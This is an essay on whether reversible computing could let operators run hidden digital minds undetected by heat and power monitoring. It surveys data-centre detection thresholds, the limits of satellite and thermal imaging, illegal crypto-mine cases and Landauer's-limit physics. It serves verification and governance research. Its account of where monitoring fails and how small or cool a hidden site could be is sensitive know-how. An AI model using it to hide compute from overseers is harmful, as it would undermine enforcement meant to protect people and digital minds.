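# Reversible and low-energy computing and the detection of hidden digital minds by heat and power

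## Why heat and electricity could reveal a hidden mind

A digital mind is a mind that runs as a program on a computer. The term covers detailed emulations of human brains and any AI systems that prove to be sentient. A society that limited the number of running copies, called instances, would need a way to find computers running them in secret. One possible method is thermodynamic detection, which looks for the electricity that such computers draw and the heat that they release. Reversible computing could undermine this method because it avoids erasing information, which in principle lets a computer do the same work while releasing far less heat than an ordinary chip.

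No government monitors computers for digital minds today, and nobody knows whether any such minds exist. The closest practical work is a set of proposals for verifying international agreements on AI computing, which would require inspectors to find hidden data centres. The figures on what heat and power monitoring can detect come from these proposals.

### Why a society might cap running copies

The case for limiting the number of digital minds begins with the ease of copying software, which reproduces exactly and quickly wherever there is hardware to run it. Shulman and Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that a few digital minds could therefore become an enormous population within a fraction of a human lifetime. A universal basic income open to all of them could soon exhaust public funds, and whoever could pay for the most voting copies could win an election.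 To judge whether restrictions would be fair, Shulman and Bostrom imagine humans who could reproduce as easily. If people could turn garden debris into a baby every few minutes, societies would probably restrict reproduction, perhaps by making parents post a bond for the child's needs or by issuing permits under a quota, which is the human equivalent of a cap on instances.

The welfare of the copies matters too. Firms and states that create minds for profit may not feel a parent's sympathy for them, and a mind inside a private computer could be severely mistreated without anyone outside seeing it. For these reasons, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively conclude in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing minds, including privately owned computers. They suggest a digital inspector that has full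 access to a machine and then discards its memories of everything except whether it found a crime, but the inspector would still have to know which machine to inspect.

The essay *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance* favours a cap of zero, with no digital minds created until conditions improve, for example until researchers can work out what such minds' interests are. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests something closer to a licence, with minimum standards for the kinds of minds that may exist, such as being able to refuse a task for good reasons.

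A register of legal copies would help with enforcement. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a scheme in which banks, airlines and other businesses would refuse to deal with unregistered AI agents. The proposal acknowledges that this cannot stop anyone from copying an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, onto hardware outside the scheme. The refusal would have little effect on a mind that somebody holds captive in order to abuse it, because such a mind never needs a bank account.

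There could be many digital minds. One argument in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, is that training a mind costs so much that whoever succeeded would quickly run thousands to millions of copies. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) gives a range from almost none to billions by 2050, based on assumptions it calls speculative. It also finds that a shortage of hardware is unlikely to hold the population down, which would leave law to limit it.

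### Stored files and running minds

A digital mind that is not running is a file, stored as magnetised spots on a disk or trapped charge in a memory chip. It can stay there for years without power, and because its bits do not change, it gives off no heat. Inspectors using thermodynamic detection can therefore enforce a limit on running minds but not a ban on owning copies, and they lose track of a mind as soon as its operator pauses it.

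To run the file, a computer must change the physical state of its circuits billions of times a second. In an ordinary chip, each change pushes charge through a resistance and turns electrical energy into heat. Reversible hardware would lose much less energy. *Reversible Agents* (Hanson 1992) examines what losses would remain for an intelligent robot on such hardware. The gates would still lose energy to something like friction, but they would lose less if they ran more slowly. The robot would also have to erase some of what it learned. A reversible computer can clear its memory by running a computation backwards, but only while the facts that the computation started from still hold. Hanson's robot explores a maze whose walls jump about. Once a wall has moved, the robot cannot retrace its steps to undo the old measurement, so it has to erase the record, which gives off heat. Even a mind sealed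 off from the world would lose some energy, because an agent with a finite memory that runs indefinitely at constant speed cannot reverse all of its computation. Hanson called the survey preliminary, but it indicates fairly clearly that a running mind gives off some heat on any hardware.

### Power in, heat out

A joule, the standard unit of energy, is roughly the work needed to lift a 100-gram weight by one metre. A watt is one joule per second, so watts measure how fast a device uses energy. A kilowatt is a thousand watts and a megawatt a million. Energies for single bits are much smaller and are often given in units of kT, where T is the absolute temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. kT sets the scale of the energy in random thermal motion. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, it is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Landauer's limit, the least heat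 that erasing one bit can release, is about 0.7 kT.

Energy does not vanish, so the electricity that enters a computer has to go somewhere:

*electrical power in = heat out + energy stored per second + energy sent away in other forms per second*

The last two terms are small. A server can store very little energy. If a 20-kilogram machine drew 1 kilowatt and could not shed its heat, it would warm by roughly four degrees a minute and overheat within about a quarter of an hour. The signals it sends along a cable carry a tiny share of the power, and the motion of the air from its fans turns into heat. *Slysh haloes* (Garrett, 2026) applies the same accounting to civilisations, which astronomers hope to find by their waste heat. A civilisation could avoid releasing absorbed energy as heat only by storing it or beaming it away, and storage eventually fills up. In data centres, nearly all the electricity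 that computing equipment uses becomes heat, as Umland, Goetzler and colleagues note in *Can an AI Chatbot Help Heat Your House?*, a 2026 conference paper on using that heat.

Averaged over a long enough time, a meter on the supply cable and a perfect heat sensor around the building would therefore measure the same number of watts. In practice, electricity is easier to measure because it arrives in one place, while heat leaves through walls, vents and cooling water. Heat is harder to avoid, though, because a site with its own generator doesn't register on the grid's meters but still has to shed all its heat, including the generator's. Piping the heat to nearby homes moves it without reducing it.

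A reversible circuit that recovers its signal energy draws less electricity. The readings on the power meter and the heat sensor therefore fall together, so neither instrument can make up for what the other misses.

How far they fall depends on three factors:

*power = operations per second × energy per operation × overhead for cooling and supply*

An operation is one elementary step, such as multiplying two numbers. Any step will do, as long as the first two factors use the same one. The overhead, which engineers call PUE, is the whole facility's energy use divided by that of its computing equipment. Modern data centres reach about 1.1, according to *High-level environmental sustainability guidelines for large accelerator facilities* (2025), so each 10 watts of computing needs about 1 watt more, mostly for cooling. The overhead is much higher for circuits that work only near absolute zero,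 because it includes the energy used by their refrigerators.

A computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second at 10⁻¹² joules each uses 1,000 watts for computing, or 1,100 watts in total with an overhead factor of 1.1. The speed and energy per operation are round figures of the same order as those of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. If the energy per operation fell a thousandfold and nothing else changed, the total would be 1.1 watts, about what a night light uses.

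Wright, Zackrisson and Lisse observe in *Technosignatures in the Thermal Infrared* (2019) that computers now use several orders of magnitude less energy per computation than those of the 1960s, yet their total consumption has risen by several orders of magnitude, and all of it still leaves as heat. Better efficiency reduces the power use and heat of a fixed amount of computing. Unlike the computer industry, a clandestine operator would have a reason to keep that amount fixed, but could just as well use the saved energy to run more minds.

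### The argument against thermodynamic detection

No published work appears to connect reversible computing with the policing of digital minds. Hanson's paper on robots comes nearest, since it puts minds on reversible hardware, but it does not consider how anyone would find them. Astronomers have touched on a similar problem. Wright, in *Dyson Spheres* (2020), left open whether reversible computing could beat the thermodynamic limits that usually go into estimates of a civilisation's waste heat. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), treated it as an important way round Landauer's limit, while holding that even the most advanced civilisation would have to perform some operations that release heat. A case against thermodynamic detection therefore has to combine separate literatures on the physics of computing, chip design, the verification of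 AI agreements and the nature of digital minds. It has five premises:

1. Monitoring finds only loads that stand out from their surroundings.
2. The energy per operation can fall by orders of magnitude.
3. Costs in speed, cooling and hardware do not cancel that fall.
4. A mind needs only a modest rate of operations.
5. No other evidence fills the gap.

The conclusion is that monitoring would miss a population of hidden minds large enough to matter.

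There is good evidence that heat and power use reveal large computing sites more reliably than small ones. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of AI chips uses about as much power as a small city and generally has a distinctive thermal signature, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) concluded that if violations came to need less computing, the search for hidden capacity would be the first part of an AI agreement to fail, because smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings and there are far more buildings to check. They estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites of 10 megawatts or more, which corresponds to about 10,000 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of 10,000 H100 chips) at 1 kilowatt each. The average US home needs 49 million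 British thermal units a year for space and water heating, by the figures that Umland and colleagues use. This averages about 1.6 kilowatts, more than a single H100-equivalent gives off.

The doubt about energy per operation is more about engineering than physics. Christof Teuscher, who studies unconventional computing at Portland State University, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that reversible designs could save "potentially orders of magnitude" of energy. Forecasts of when this will happen have slipped. In 1992 Hanson expected the loss per logic operation to drop below one bit's worth of entropy by 2015. His later essay *A Future Of Pipes* (Hanson, 2013) put the comparable date at about 2035.

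The same essay shows why an operator might not reduce energy use as far as possible. Reversible gates waste less energy per operation when they run slowly, so an operator can reduce heat by running more hardware at lower speed. Hanson calculates that the total cost is lowest when the operator spends as much on energy and cooling as on the computers. An operator who wanted secrecy would buy more machines than that to reduce heat further, but investigators could then look for the extra machines.

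The number of operations per second a mind needs is very uncertain, and it depends on how fast the mind runs. Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation. If so, a mind running at a hundredth of normal speed would need a hundredth of the operations per second and would experience less than four days in a calendar year. A cap on the number of instances would count it in full, although a regulator who cared about total suffering would give it far less weight.

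The last premise does not depend on thermodynamics. Chips could be traced through their makers and buyers, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking new AI chips to hold up better than searching for hidden sites, because so few firms can make the chips. If they are right, a hidden population could evade every heat sensor and still be found through its hardware.

The power identity links the physical premises. The number of instances that could run unseen at one site equals the detection threshold, the smallest load that a method can reliably tell from its surroundings, divided by the power that one instance needs. If the threshold is high enough, that number may be large even on ordinary chips, and reversible computing would then widen a gap in detection that already exists. The number of hidden minds that would matter depends on the reason for the cap. A few hundred would hardly affect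 an election or a welfare budget, but a cap meant to prevent abuse fails with the first hidden victim. If two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one, as Bostrom and Shulman propose, each further copy adds as much harm as the first.

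## How small a load heat and power monitoring can find

Monitoring can find a hidden computer only if an instrument registers the extra heat or electricity and whoever reads the instrument can tell that the source is a computer and not, say, a bakery. A load usually has to be much larger to be recognised as a computer than to be measured. A good thermal camera can register the warmth of a hundred AI chips beneath a roof, but many ordinary buildings are just as warm.

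### From watts to degrees

When computers start up inside a building, the building warms until it sheds heat as fast as they produce it. If all the heat left through the roof, the roof's temperature would rise by roughly

*ΔT ≈ P / (hA)*

Here ΔT is the rise in degrees, P is the heat in watts, A is the roof's area in square metres, and h is a coefficient that combines the heat carried off by moving air with the heat the surface radiates. h is about 10 watts per square metre per degree in still air and 30 or more in a strong wind, so 20 is a reasonable value for a light breeze. At that value, a roof of 2,000 square metres, a little over a quarter of a football pitch, loses 40 kilowatts for each degree it warms.

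A load of 1 kilowatt, about one H100-equivalent, warms this roof by 0.025 degrees, and 100 kilowatts warms it by 2.5 degrees. For 10 megawatts the formula gives 250 degrees, which would destroy the electronics inside, so a site of that size has to carry its heat outside some other way. Smaller computer rooms usually have air conditioning that also carries heat outside, so these roof figures are upper limits.

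By day, sunlight swamps most of this. Full sun delivers about 1,000 watts per square metre. A dark roof of 2,000 square metres that absorbs nine-tenths of it takes in 1.8 megawatts and warms by 45 degrees, while a pale roof of the same size that absorbs three-tenths warms by 15. The difference in absorbed heat between the two roofs is 1.2 megawatts, 12 times the heat from a 100-kilowatt computer room underneath.

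Roof temperature still varies at night, without the sun. A roof under a clear sky radiates more heat than it receives and can fall several degrees below the air temperature, depending on its material, the humidity and the wind. About ten people give off one kilowatt of body heat, and lighting, people and office equipment together typically release 10 to 20 watts per square metre of floor. In a single-storey building of this size, that is 20 to 40 kilowatts, which warms the roof by half a degree to a degree. Winter heating adds more wherever the insulation is poor.

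Good thermal cameras can distinguish temperature differences of about 0.05 degrees. Such a camera would miss 1 kilowatt of heat spread across the whole roof. It would easily detect the 2.5-degree rise from 100 kilowatts, but neighbouring roofs differ by that much anyway.

### Looking for the cooling equipment

Operators of large sites move heat outdoors through chillers, which work like large air conditioners, or through cooling towers, which evaporate water. This equipment is big enough to see in ordinary daylight photographs, and analysts who study data centres from above rely on it more than on heat.

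The research group Epoch AI, which maintains a public database of large AI data centres, looks for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Warehouses and factories rarely have all of these together. The cooling units also reveal roughly how much power the computers can use:

*computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

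The overhead allows for the heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch's analysts estimate the capacity of each cooling unit from features such as the number and diameter of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit document.

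Results are not always that close. Epoch expects about four in five of its estimates of computing power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but mistaking the type of equipment can cause much larger errors. When its analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports estimates of about 200 to 500 megawatts for Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, compared with a published figure of 300 megawatts.

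Epoch can measure a site this way once it knows where to look, but finding a site that nobody has mentioned is much harder. It learns of most data centres from company announcements, news reports, social media and existing databases, then uses satellite images to identify the address. The Federation of American Scientists considers daylight images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because even very large ones can look too generic and smaller ones may occupy existing commercial buildings with no distinctive features. Epoch estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably not hidden, since Epoch prioritises the largest sites and acknowledges that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant share.

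Some large sites lack the main clue, obvious cooling fans outside. A standard Amazon data centre has none, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch expects such designs to become less workable as engineers pack more power into each building. Reversible hardware would make them more workable because it would need less cooling equipment.

### From ten megawatts to a hundred kilowatts

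Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how the evidence weakens as a site gets smaller. They used government survey data to compare the cooling equipment and electricity use of AI sites of three sizes with those of ordinary American buildings.

| Computing capacity | Power | Typical cooling equipment | US commercial buildings with similar equipment | Other customers with a similar steady load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
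| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants | Cooling towers: 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of the rest | Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, large hospital and university campuses |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or concrete pad | Central chillers: 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space | Large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
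| 100 H100-equivalents | 100 kW | Outdoor condensers like those of ordinary air conditioning | Packaged air-conditioning units: 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor space | Mid-size businesses with refrigeration or round-the-clock operations |

A 10-megawatt AI site needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts and mostly serve much larger buildings, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard an array of towers beside such a small building as an anomaly. But a cooling tower alone is not enough to identify an AI site, because the United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, and the 3% of smaller ones with cooling towers still number well over 100,000. The AI site differs in the size of its equipment. It has a row of tall towers on the ground, while other small buildings have a modest unit on the roof.

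A 1-megawatt site has no cooling towers. It uses air-cooled chillers instead, which are long boxes like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A 100-kilowatt computer room fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, and its condensers look like those on other buildings. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites and can photograph a building from the side, but their pictures still show only the outside.

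Electricity records lose their value over the same range, because smaller loads are much more common. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. Inspectors could plausibly check that many, although the estimate probably misses many Chinese and corporate sites. They would also have to check industrial plants and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Above 100 kilowatts, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, and the United States alone has millions of mid-size businesses with comparable loads.

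The satellite threshold of 10 megawatts rests on a single study. In 2025 Joshua Clymer tested a classifier, a program that detects data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, at 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The smallest included a university's computing cluster.

Four sites is a very small sample, and a method that could find half of all small data centres would miss all four about one time in 16. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier could start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the study does not establish a lower bound on what is detectable, and that intelligence agencies may do better than open research. Their threshold also applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide.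 They think that deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out.

### Thermal images from orbit

Thermal satellites measure infrared radiation, which increases with temperature, and could in principle detect heat from a roof that looks ordinary in a photograph. Their main limitation used to be resolution. The American Landsat satellites record surface temperature at 100 metres per pixel every 16 days, according to *HeatMat* (2026), a study that simulates heat in cities. A 2,000-square-metre roof fills only a fifth of a 10,000-square-metre pixel, so averaging with the surroundings reduces the 2.5 degrees of warming from a 100-kilowatt load to half a degree.

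HotSat-2, a satellite from the British company SatVu launched on 30 March 2026, has a much finer resolution of 3.5 metres, so the same roof would cover about 160 pixels. It entered commercial service in June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026).

The published examples are encouraging, but they show large sites at known addresses. In a poster for HAQAST, a NASA applied-science team, Friedland and Holloway of the University of Wisconsin–Madison used Landsat images from the first half of 2022 to show that a large data centre in Atlanta was visibly warmer than its surroundings. An image from SatVu's earlier satellite shows a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, in enough detail to tell which rooftop chillers and transformers were running. The mine is probably one that uses 700 megawatts, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking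 from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) also advertises the ability to detect when a new data centre starts operating, often days or weeks before any announcement, but this is a sales claim addressed to investors who already know which building they have funded.

Without an address to check, a single pass over the United Kingdom would take about 15,000 SatVu scenes, each covering 16 square kilometres. Analysts would then need to tell data centres from other buildings. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for a steady temperature, since the chips run and need cooling around the clock and a data centre may therefore stay within a narrow range all day. They rate infrared satellites as highly feasible for detecting data centres in use, with less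 than a year of preparation. A steady temperature would distinguish a data centre from an office or a school, but probably not from a cold store or a factory that runs day and night. Nobody appears to have published a test of how many small data centres a thermal satellite can find among ordinary buildings, and the Federation of American Scientists leaves thermal imaging to future research.

Heat released into the sea is harder to detect than heat released into the air. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, considered an underwater site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, drawing 150 to 200 megawatts. They concluded that thermal images would be unlikely to reveal it outside shallow, calm water, because the heat would spread through so much seawater that the surface temperature would change by less than the natural variation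 of 0.3 to 0.5 degrees. Larger heat sources can be visible. Researchers have used satellites to follow the warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant of about 5,900 megawatts for up to 100 kilometres. HotSat-2's sharper pixels would not solve the problem for smaller sites, because it observes in a different infrared band from the one that satellites use to measure absolute sea temperatures.

Teague and colleagues nevertheless think underwater sites are an unlikely way to evade a treaty, because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs and satellites can track the ships used for construction and maintenance. Their result still shows that a threshold in watts depends on where the heat goes. A load in the sea could be invisible to thermal sensors even at 15 to 20 times the size that Clymer's classifier reliably found on land.

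### Electricity records and illegal mines

The best field evidence on small hidden loads comes from cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform enormous numbers of calculations to earn digital coins. Like AI servers, mining machines are compact and run day and night. Some governments ban mining, and some miners steal their electricity, so police and utilities have had reason to look for the machines.

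Kuwait found its cryptocurrency miners mainly through their electricity use. *100 Homes in Al-Wafra Caught Using Power for Crypto Mining* (Arab Times, 2025) reports that the electricity ministry inspected the residential area of Al-Wafra in April 2025, after an unusual rise in consumption, and identified about 100 homes. Their consumption was extremely high and hardly varied between day and night or from season to season. Some used more than 100,000 kilowatt-hours in March, about 20 times as much as their neighbours, or an average of 134 kilowatts against roughly 7. The authorities identify suspect homes by comparing smart-meter data with typical household use, according to *MEW cuts power supply to crypto mining homes, amid legal crackdown* (The Times Kuwait).

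Arab Times' *Kuwait saves 15M dinars in energy costs with crypto mining crackdown* (2025) reports ministry figures showing that the load on the area's main transformer stations fell from 85 to 36 megawatts after the crackdown. Divided among 100 homes, the 49-megawatt drop would be 490 kilowatts each, more than three times the 134 kilowatts implied by the ministry's example. Either some homes drew far more than 134 kilowatts, or miners the inspectors had not identified also switched off. In the second case, the list of suspect homes accounted for only part of the mining load included in the district total.

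Electricity records thus revealed individual loads of about 100 kilowatts, a hundredth of the satellite threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten consider such records uninformative at that size, but the Kuwaiti machines were in houses, where a steady 134 kilowatts is extraordinary, although it would be normal for a supermarket. The smallest detectable load also varies between households. A single H100-equivalent running all month uses about 740 kilowatt-hours. In Al-Wafra that would add some 15% to a typical neighbour's consumption, which a larger family or an old air conditioner could explain just as well. In an average American home it would nearly double the electricity bill.

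Malaysia has found far more mines, many of them probably smaller. Its national utility told parliament in 2025 that it had detected 13,827 premises using power illegally for mining since 2020, DW reported. The losses came to at least 4.57 billion ringgit, or about $1.1 billion, according to The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025). The average loss was about 330,000 ringgit per site, which would buy 660,000 kilowatt-hours at an assumed price of half a ringgit each. That is enough to run a 75-kilowatt load for one year or a 25-kilowatt load for three.

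These numbers do not give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many mines the Malaysian authorities missed. It is also unclear how many of the mines were found by their heat. The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025) reports that police fly thermal drones over shops and abandoned houses, carry handheld sensors that detect irregular power use, and follow up noise complaints from residents. Theft also makes the mines easier to find, because it leaves a gap between the electricity a utility supplies to a street and the amount it bills there, and gives the utility a financial reason to investigate. Hidden digital minds running on paid-for electricity would leave no such gap.

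Police can detect the heat from a computing site and still misidentify its source. In May 2021, a police drone detected a lot of heat from an industrial unit in Sandwell, England, and the officers who broke in expected a cannabis farm. They found a Bitcoin mine, according to Fortune's *British cops thought they were busting a pot farm* (2021). It had about 100 computers, according to The National's *Bitcoin mining operation stealing electricity shut down by UK police*. At the 1 to 3 kilowatts typical of mining machines, they would have drawn 100 to 300 kilowatts in total. The police still found the mine because they took its heat as a sign of another illegal operation. They would not have applied for a warrant if they had attributed the heat to a legal business.

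The police sent the drone to Sandwell only after reports of people visiting the unit at odd hours. Police in Spain also made enquiries before entering a smaller site, a stable with an illegal electricity supply, where they found a little over 21 mining machines using perhaps 20 to 65 kilowatts in total. They first suspected cannabis but expected a mine by the time they went in, according to Snopes' *Did a Police Drug Raid Unexpectedly Find a Bitcoin Farm Instead?*

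### Searching a country and checking a building

Heat and power readings are much more useful for checking a suspect building than for searching a whole country, because a wide search produces many more false leads. Suppose ten hidden computer sites exist among a million ordinary buildings, and a test catches all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Inspectors would have about 10,000 false leads to follow. If a tip narrowed the search to 20 buildings, the same test would probably produce none. Baker and colleagues argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that satellite, aerial and infrared images could help to find hidden data centres, especially when inspectors can also visit suspect sites.

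Combining methods would shorten the list. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and electricity records as independent. If they were, and each wrongly flagged 1% of buildings, both would wrongly flag only about 100 of the million. The real number is probably higher, because a building that uses a lot of electricity also needs a lot of cooling, so a hospital or cold store that looks suspicious in the records will often look suspicious in the images too. Evidence with no link to energy use, such as chip sales records or informants, would remove more of the false leads.

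A government enforcing a cap on digital minds at home would have some advantages over the treaty inspectors discussed in these studies. National police can usually get the utility's cooperation, which they need for electricity records, and access to the airspace, which they need for drones. A foreign inspectorate may get neither. If a site generates its own power, its power plant can be easy to see. According to the Federation of American Scientists, aerial photographs of Colossus in 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, while the permits covered 15.

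All these thresholds are in watts, and they correspond to a given number of chips only if the chips are about as efficient as an H100. If hardware did ten times as much computing per watt, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw 1 megawatt and have the same kind of chillers as a hospital. If it did a thousand times as much, the site would draw 10 kilowatts, about one and a half times the average draw of an ordinary house in Al-Wafra.

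## Landauer's limit on the heat of erasing a bit

The second premise of the case against thermodynamic detection is that the energy per operation can fall by orders of magnitude. Part of that fall could come from ordinary chips, without reversible computing. These chips constantly overwrite old results, and in 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that losing information this way must release a minimum amount of heat. Today's chips release far more than that minimum, so how much they can improve depends on how close a working circuit can get to it.

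### Merging two states into one

The simplest one-bit memory is a box that holds a single gas molecule, with a removable partition across the middle. The bit is 0 if the molecule is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. To erase the bit, a machine has to put the molecule on the left, whichever side it started on, using the same steps in both cases. If the machine first measured the molecule's position and acted on the result, it would have to store that result and erase it later.

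The machine can do this in three steps:

1. It pulls out the partition, so that the molecule wanders through the whole volume V.
2. It slowly pushes in a piston from the right until the molecule has only the left half.
3. It puts the partition back and withdraws the piston.

Only the second step takes work. One molecule in a volume v at temperature T exerts an average pressure of kT/v, so halving the volume takes

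*W = ∫ (kT/v) dv, from V/2 to V, = kT ln 2*

The molecule's average energy depends only on the temperature, which has not changed. All the work therefore leaves the box as heat.

A cleverer machine could not do better on average, because of the second law of thermodynamics. In the usual account, the entropy of a memory is k times the natural logarithm of the number of equally likely states. It is k ln 2 before the erasure, when there are two possible states, and zero afterwards, when there is one. Total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q, which gives Landauer's limit:

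*Q ≥ kT ln 2*

At 300 kelvins, Landauer's limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. At 4.2 kelvins, the temperature of liquid helium, it is about 4.0 × 10⁻²³ joules, roughly 70 times less, not counting the refrigerator's energy. A room-temperature computer that erased 10¹⁵ bits per second at the limit would give off about 3 microwatts of heat.

*Back to the Future* (Frank, 2018) traces the heat to the laws of physics, which work equally well forward and backward in time. Two different detailed states of a closed system can never become the same state, because then nobody could work out the past from the present. When a chip seems to destroy a bit, it pushes the information into the random motion of nearby atoms, where it appears as heat.

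### Which operations have a minimum cost

Landauer's limit applies to operations that lose information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A circuit that keeps only the output loses the information about which pair it was. If all four input pairs are equally likely, two bits go in and the output carries about 0.8 of a bit. Losing the other 1.2 bits releases at least 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules as heat at room temperature.

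A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the input can always be worked out from the output. This makes the operation logically reversible, and Landauer's principle sets no minimum heat for it. The same is true of an AND gate that keeps its inputs alongside its output. Computation itself therefore has no known minimum heat per step, provided that the computer can eventually clear its stored results by running the computation backwards, which is called uncomputation.

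Frank and Shukla (2021), in *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing*, distinguish between erasing a random bit and erasing a computed one. A random bit uncorrelated with anything else in the computer is already entropy, and a machine can move that entropy to its surroundings without increasing the total. A computed bit is correlated with the data it came from. If a circuit erases the bit without using that data, the correlation is lost and total entropy rises permanently. Frank and Shukla think that confusing these two cases has caused much of the controversy over Landauer's principle. An ordinary processor mostly overwrites computed bits, so it cannot avoid this increase in entropy.

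### Weighing the heat of one bit

Nobody tested the limit directly for half a century because the heat from erasing one bit is very small. Physicists eventually tested it by tracking a microscopic particle and calculating the heat from its movements and the forces on it.

In *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*, Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012) made a one-bit memory from a two-micrometre glass bead in water. A laser beam that jumped between two points 10,000 times a second created two energy wells 0.9 micrometres apart, and the value of the bit depended on which well held the bead. At high laser power, the barrier between the wells was above 8 kT, and the bead stayed in its well for about 3,000 seconds on average. To erase the bit, the team lowered the barrier to 2.2 kT, pushed the bead into the chosen well by moving the water past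 it with gradually increasing force, and raised the barrier again. They typically averaged the heat over more than 600 cycles. As they made the cycles longer, the average fell towards kT ln 2 and levelled off there.

In a fuller analysis, *Information and thermodynamics*, Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) put the heat of an infinitely slow erasure at 0.72 kT, close to the theoretical 0.69 kT. But about 5% of the beads ended in the wrong well, mostly because they hopped back while the barrier was still rising. The minimum heat is lower for such incomplete erasure because some information survives. In one set of runs with an 80% success rate, the minimum was 0.19 kT and the measured average was 0.26 kT. To estimate the heat of complete erasure, the team averaged only the runs that ended in the right well.

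Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided this correction. They tracked a fluorescent bead 200 nanometres across with a camera, and every 10 milliseconds a computer adjusted the voltages on electrodes around it so that the bead moved as if it were in a double well. This let them set the barrier at 13 kT, high enough to prevent almost all stray hops. When they extrapolated to infinitely long cycles, complete erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work.

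They also ran a control in which they lowered and raised the barrier without pushing the bead to either side. The bead could end up in either well, so the memory had two possible states before and after. The work was 0.05 ± 0.03 kT, which is compatible with zero. The control matters for reversible computing because it shows that manipulating a memory takes almost no work if no information is lost. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes similar evidence from electronics, where researchers moved charge through a resistor without erasing information and dissipated much less than kT ln 2.

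### Why faster erasure costs more

In both bead experiments the heat depended on the time τ allowed for the erasure:

*Q ≈ kT ln 2 + B/τ*

B is a constant that depends on the apparatus. The second term comes from friction. A bead that travels a distance d in time τ moves at speed d/τ, and the drag from the water is proportional to that speed. If γ is the drag per unit of speed, the work against drag is γd²/τ, so doubling the time halves that work.

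For the bead in the laser trap, B was about 8 kT-seconds. A 10-second erasure therefore released about 1.5 kT, over twice the limit, and getting within 10% of the limit would have taken about two minutes. Electrons settle much faster than beads, so a circuit can have a far smaller B, but it must also erase each bit in less than a billionth of a second. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, apply the same reasoning to clocked computers that exchange heat with their surroundings. Both erasures and reversible steps release extra heat when the clock allows only a finite time.

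### John Norton's objection

The philosopher of physics John Norton has disputed the standard account of Landauer's principle for more than two decades. He argues that machines at the scale of single molecules cannot get close to the limit. If he is right, such machines must release much more heat than the limit.

In *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure* (Norton, 2025), he points out that a molecular process is never certain to finish, since random thermal motion can always undo it. The odds that it has finished depend on how much entropy ΔS it creates:

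*P(finished) / P(undone) = e^(ΔS/k)*

If an erasure creates only k ln 2 of entropy, its odds of success are two to one, too low for a usable memory. Raising the odds to 20 to one takes about 3k of entropy, more than four times as much. Norton concludes that suppressing thermal fluctuations is the main reason any molecular process must create entropy, whether or not it erases anything.

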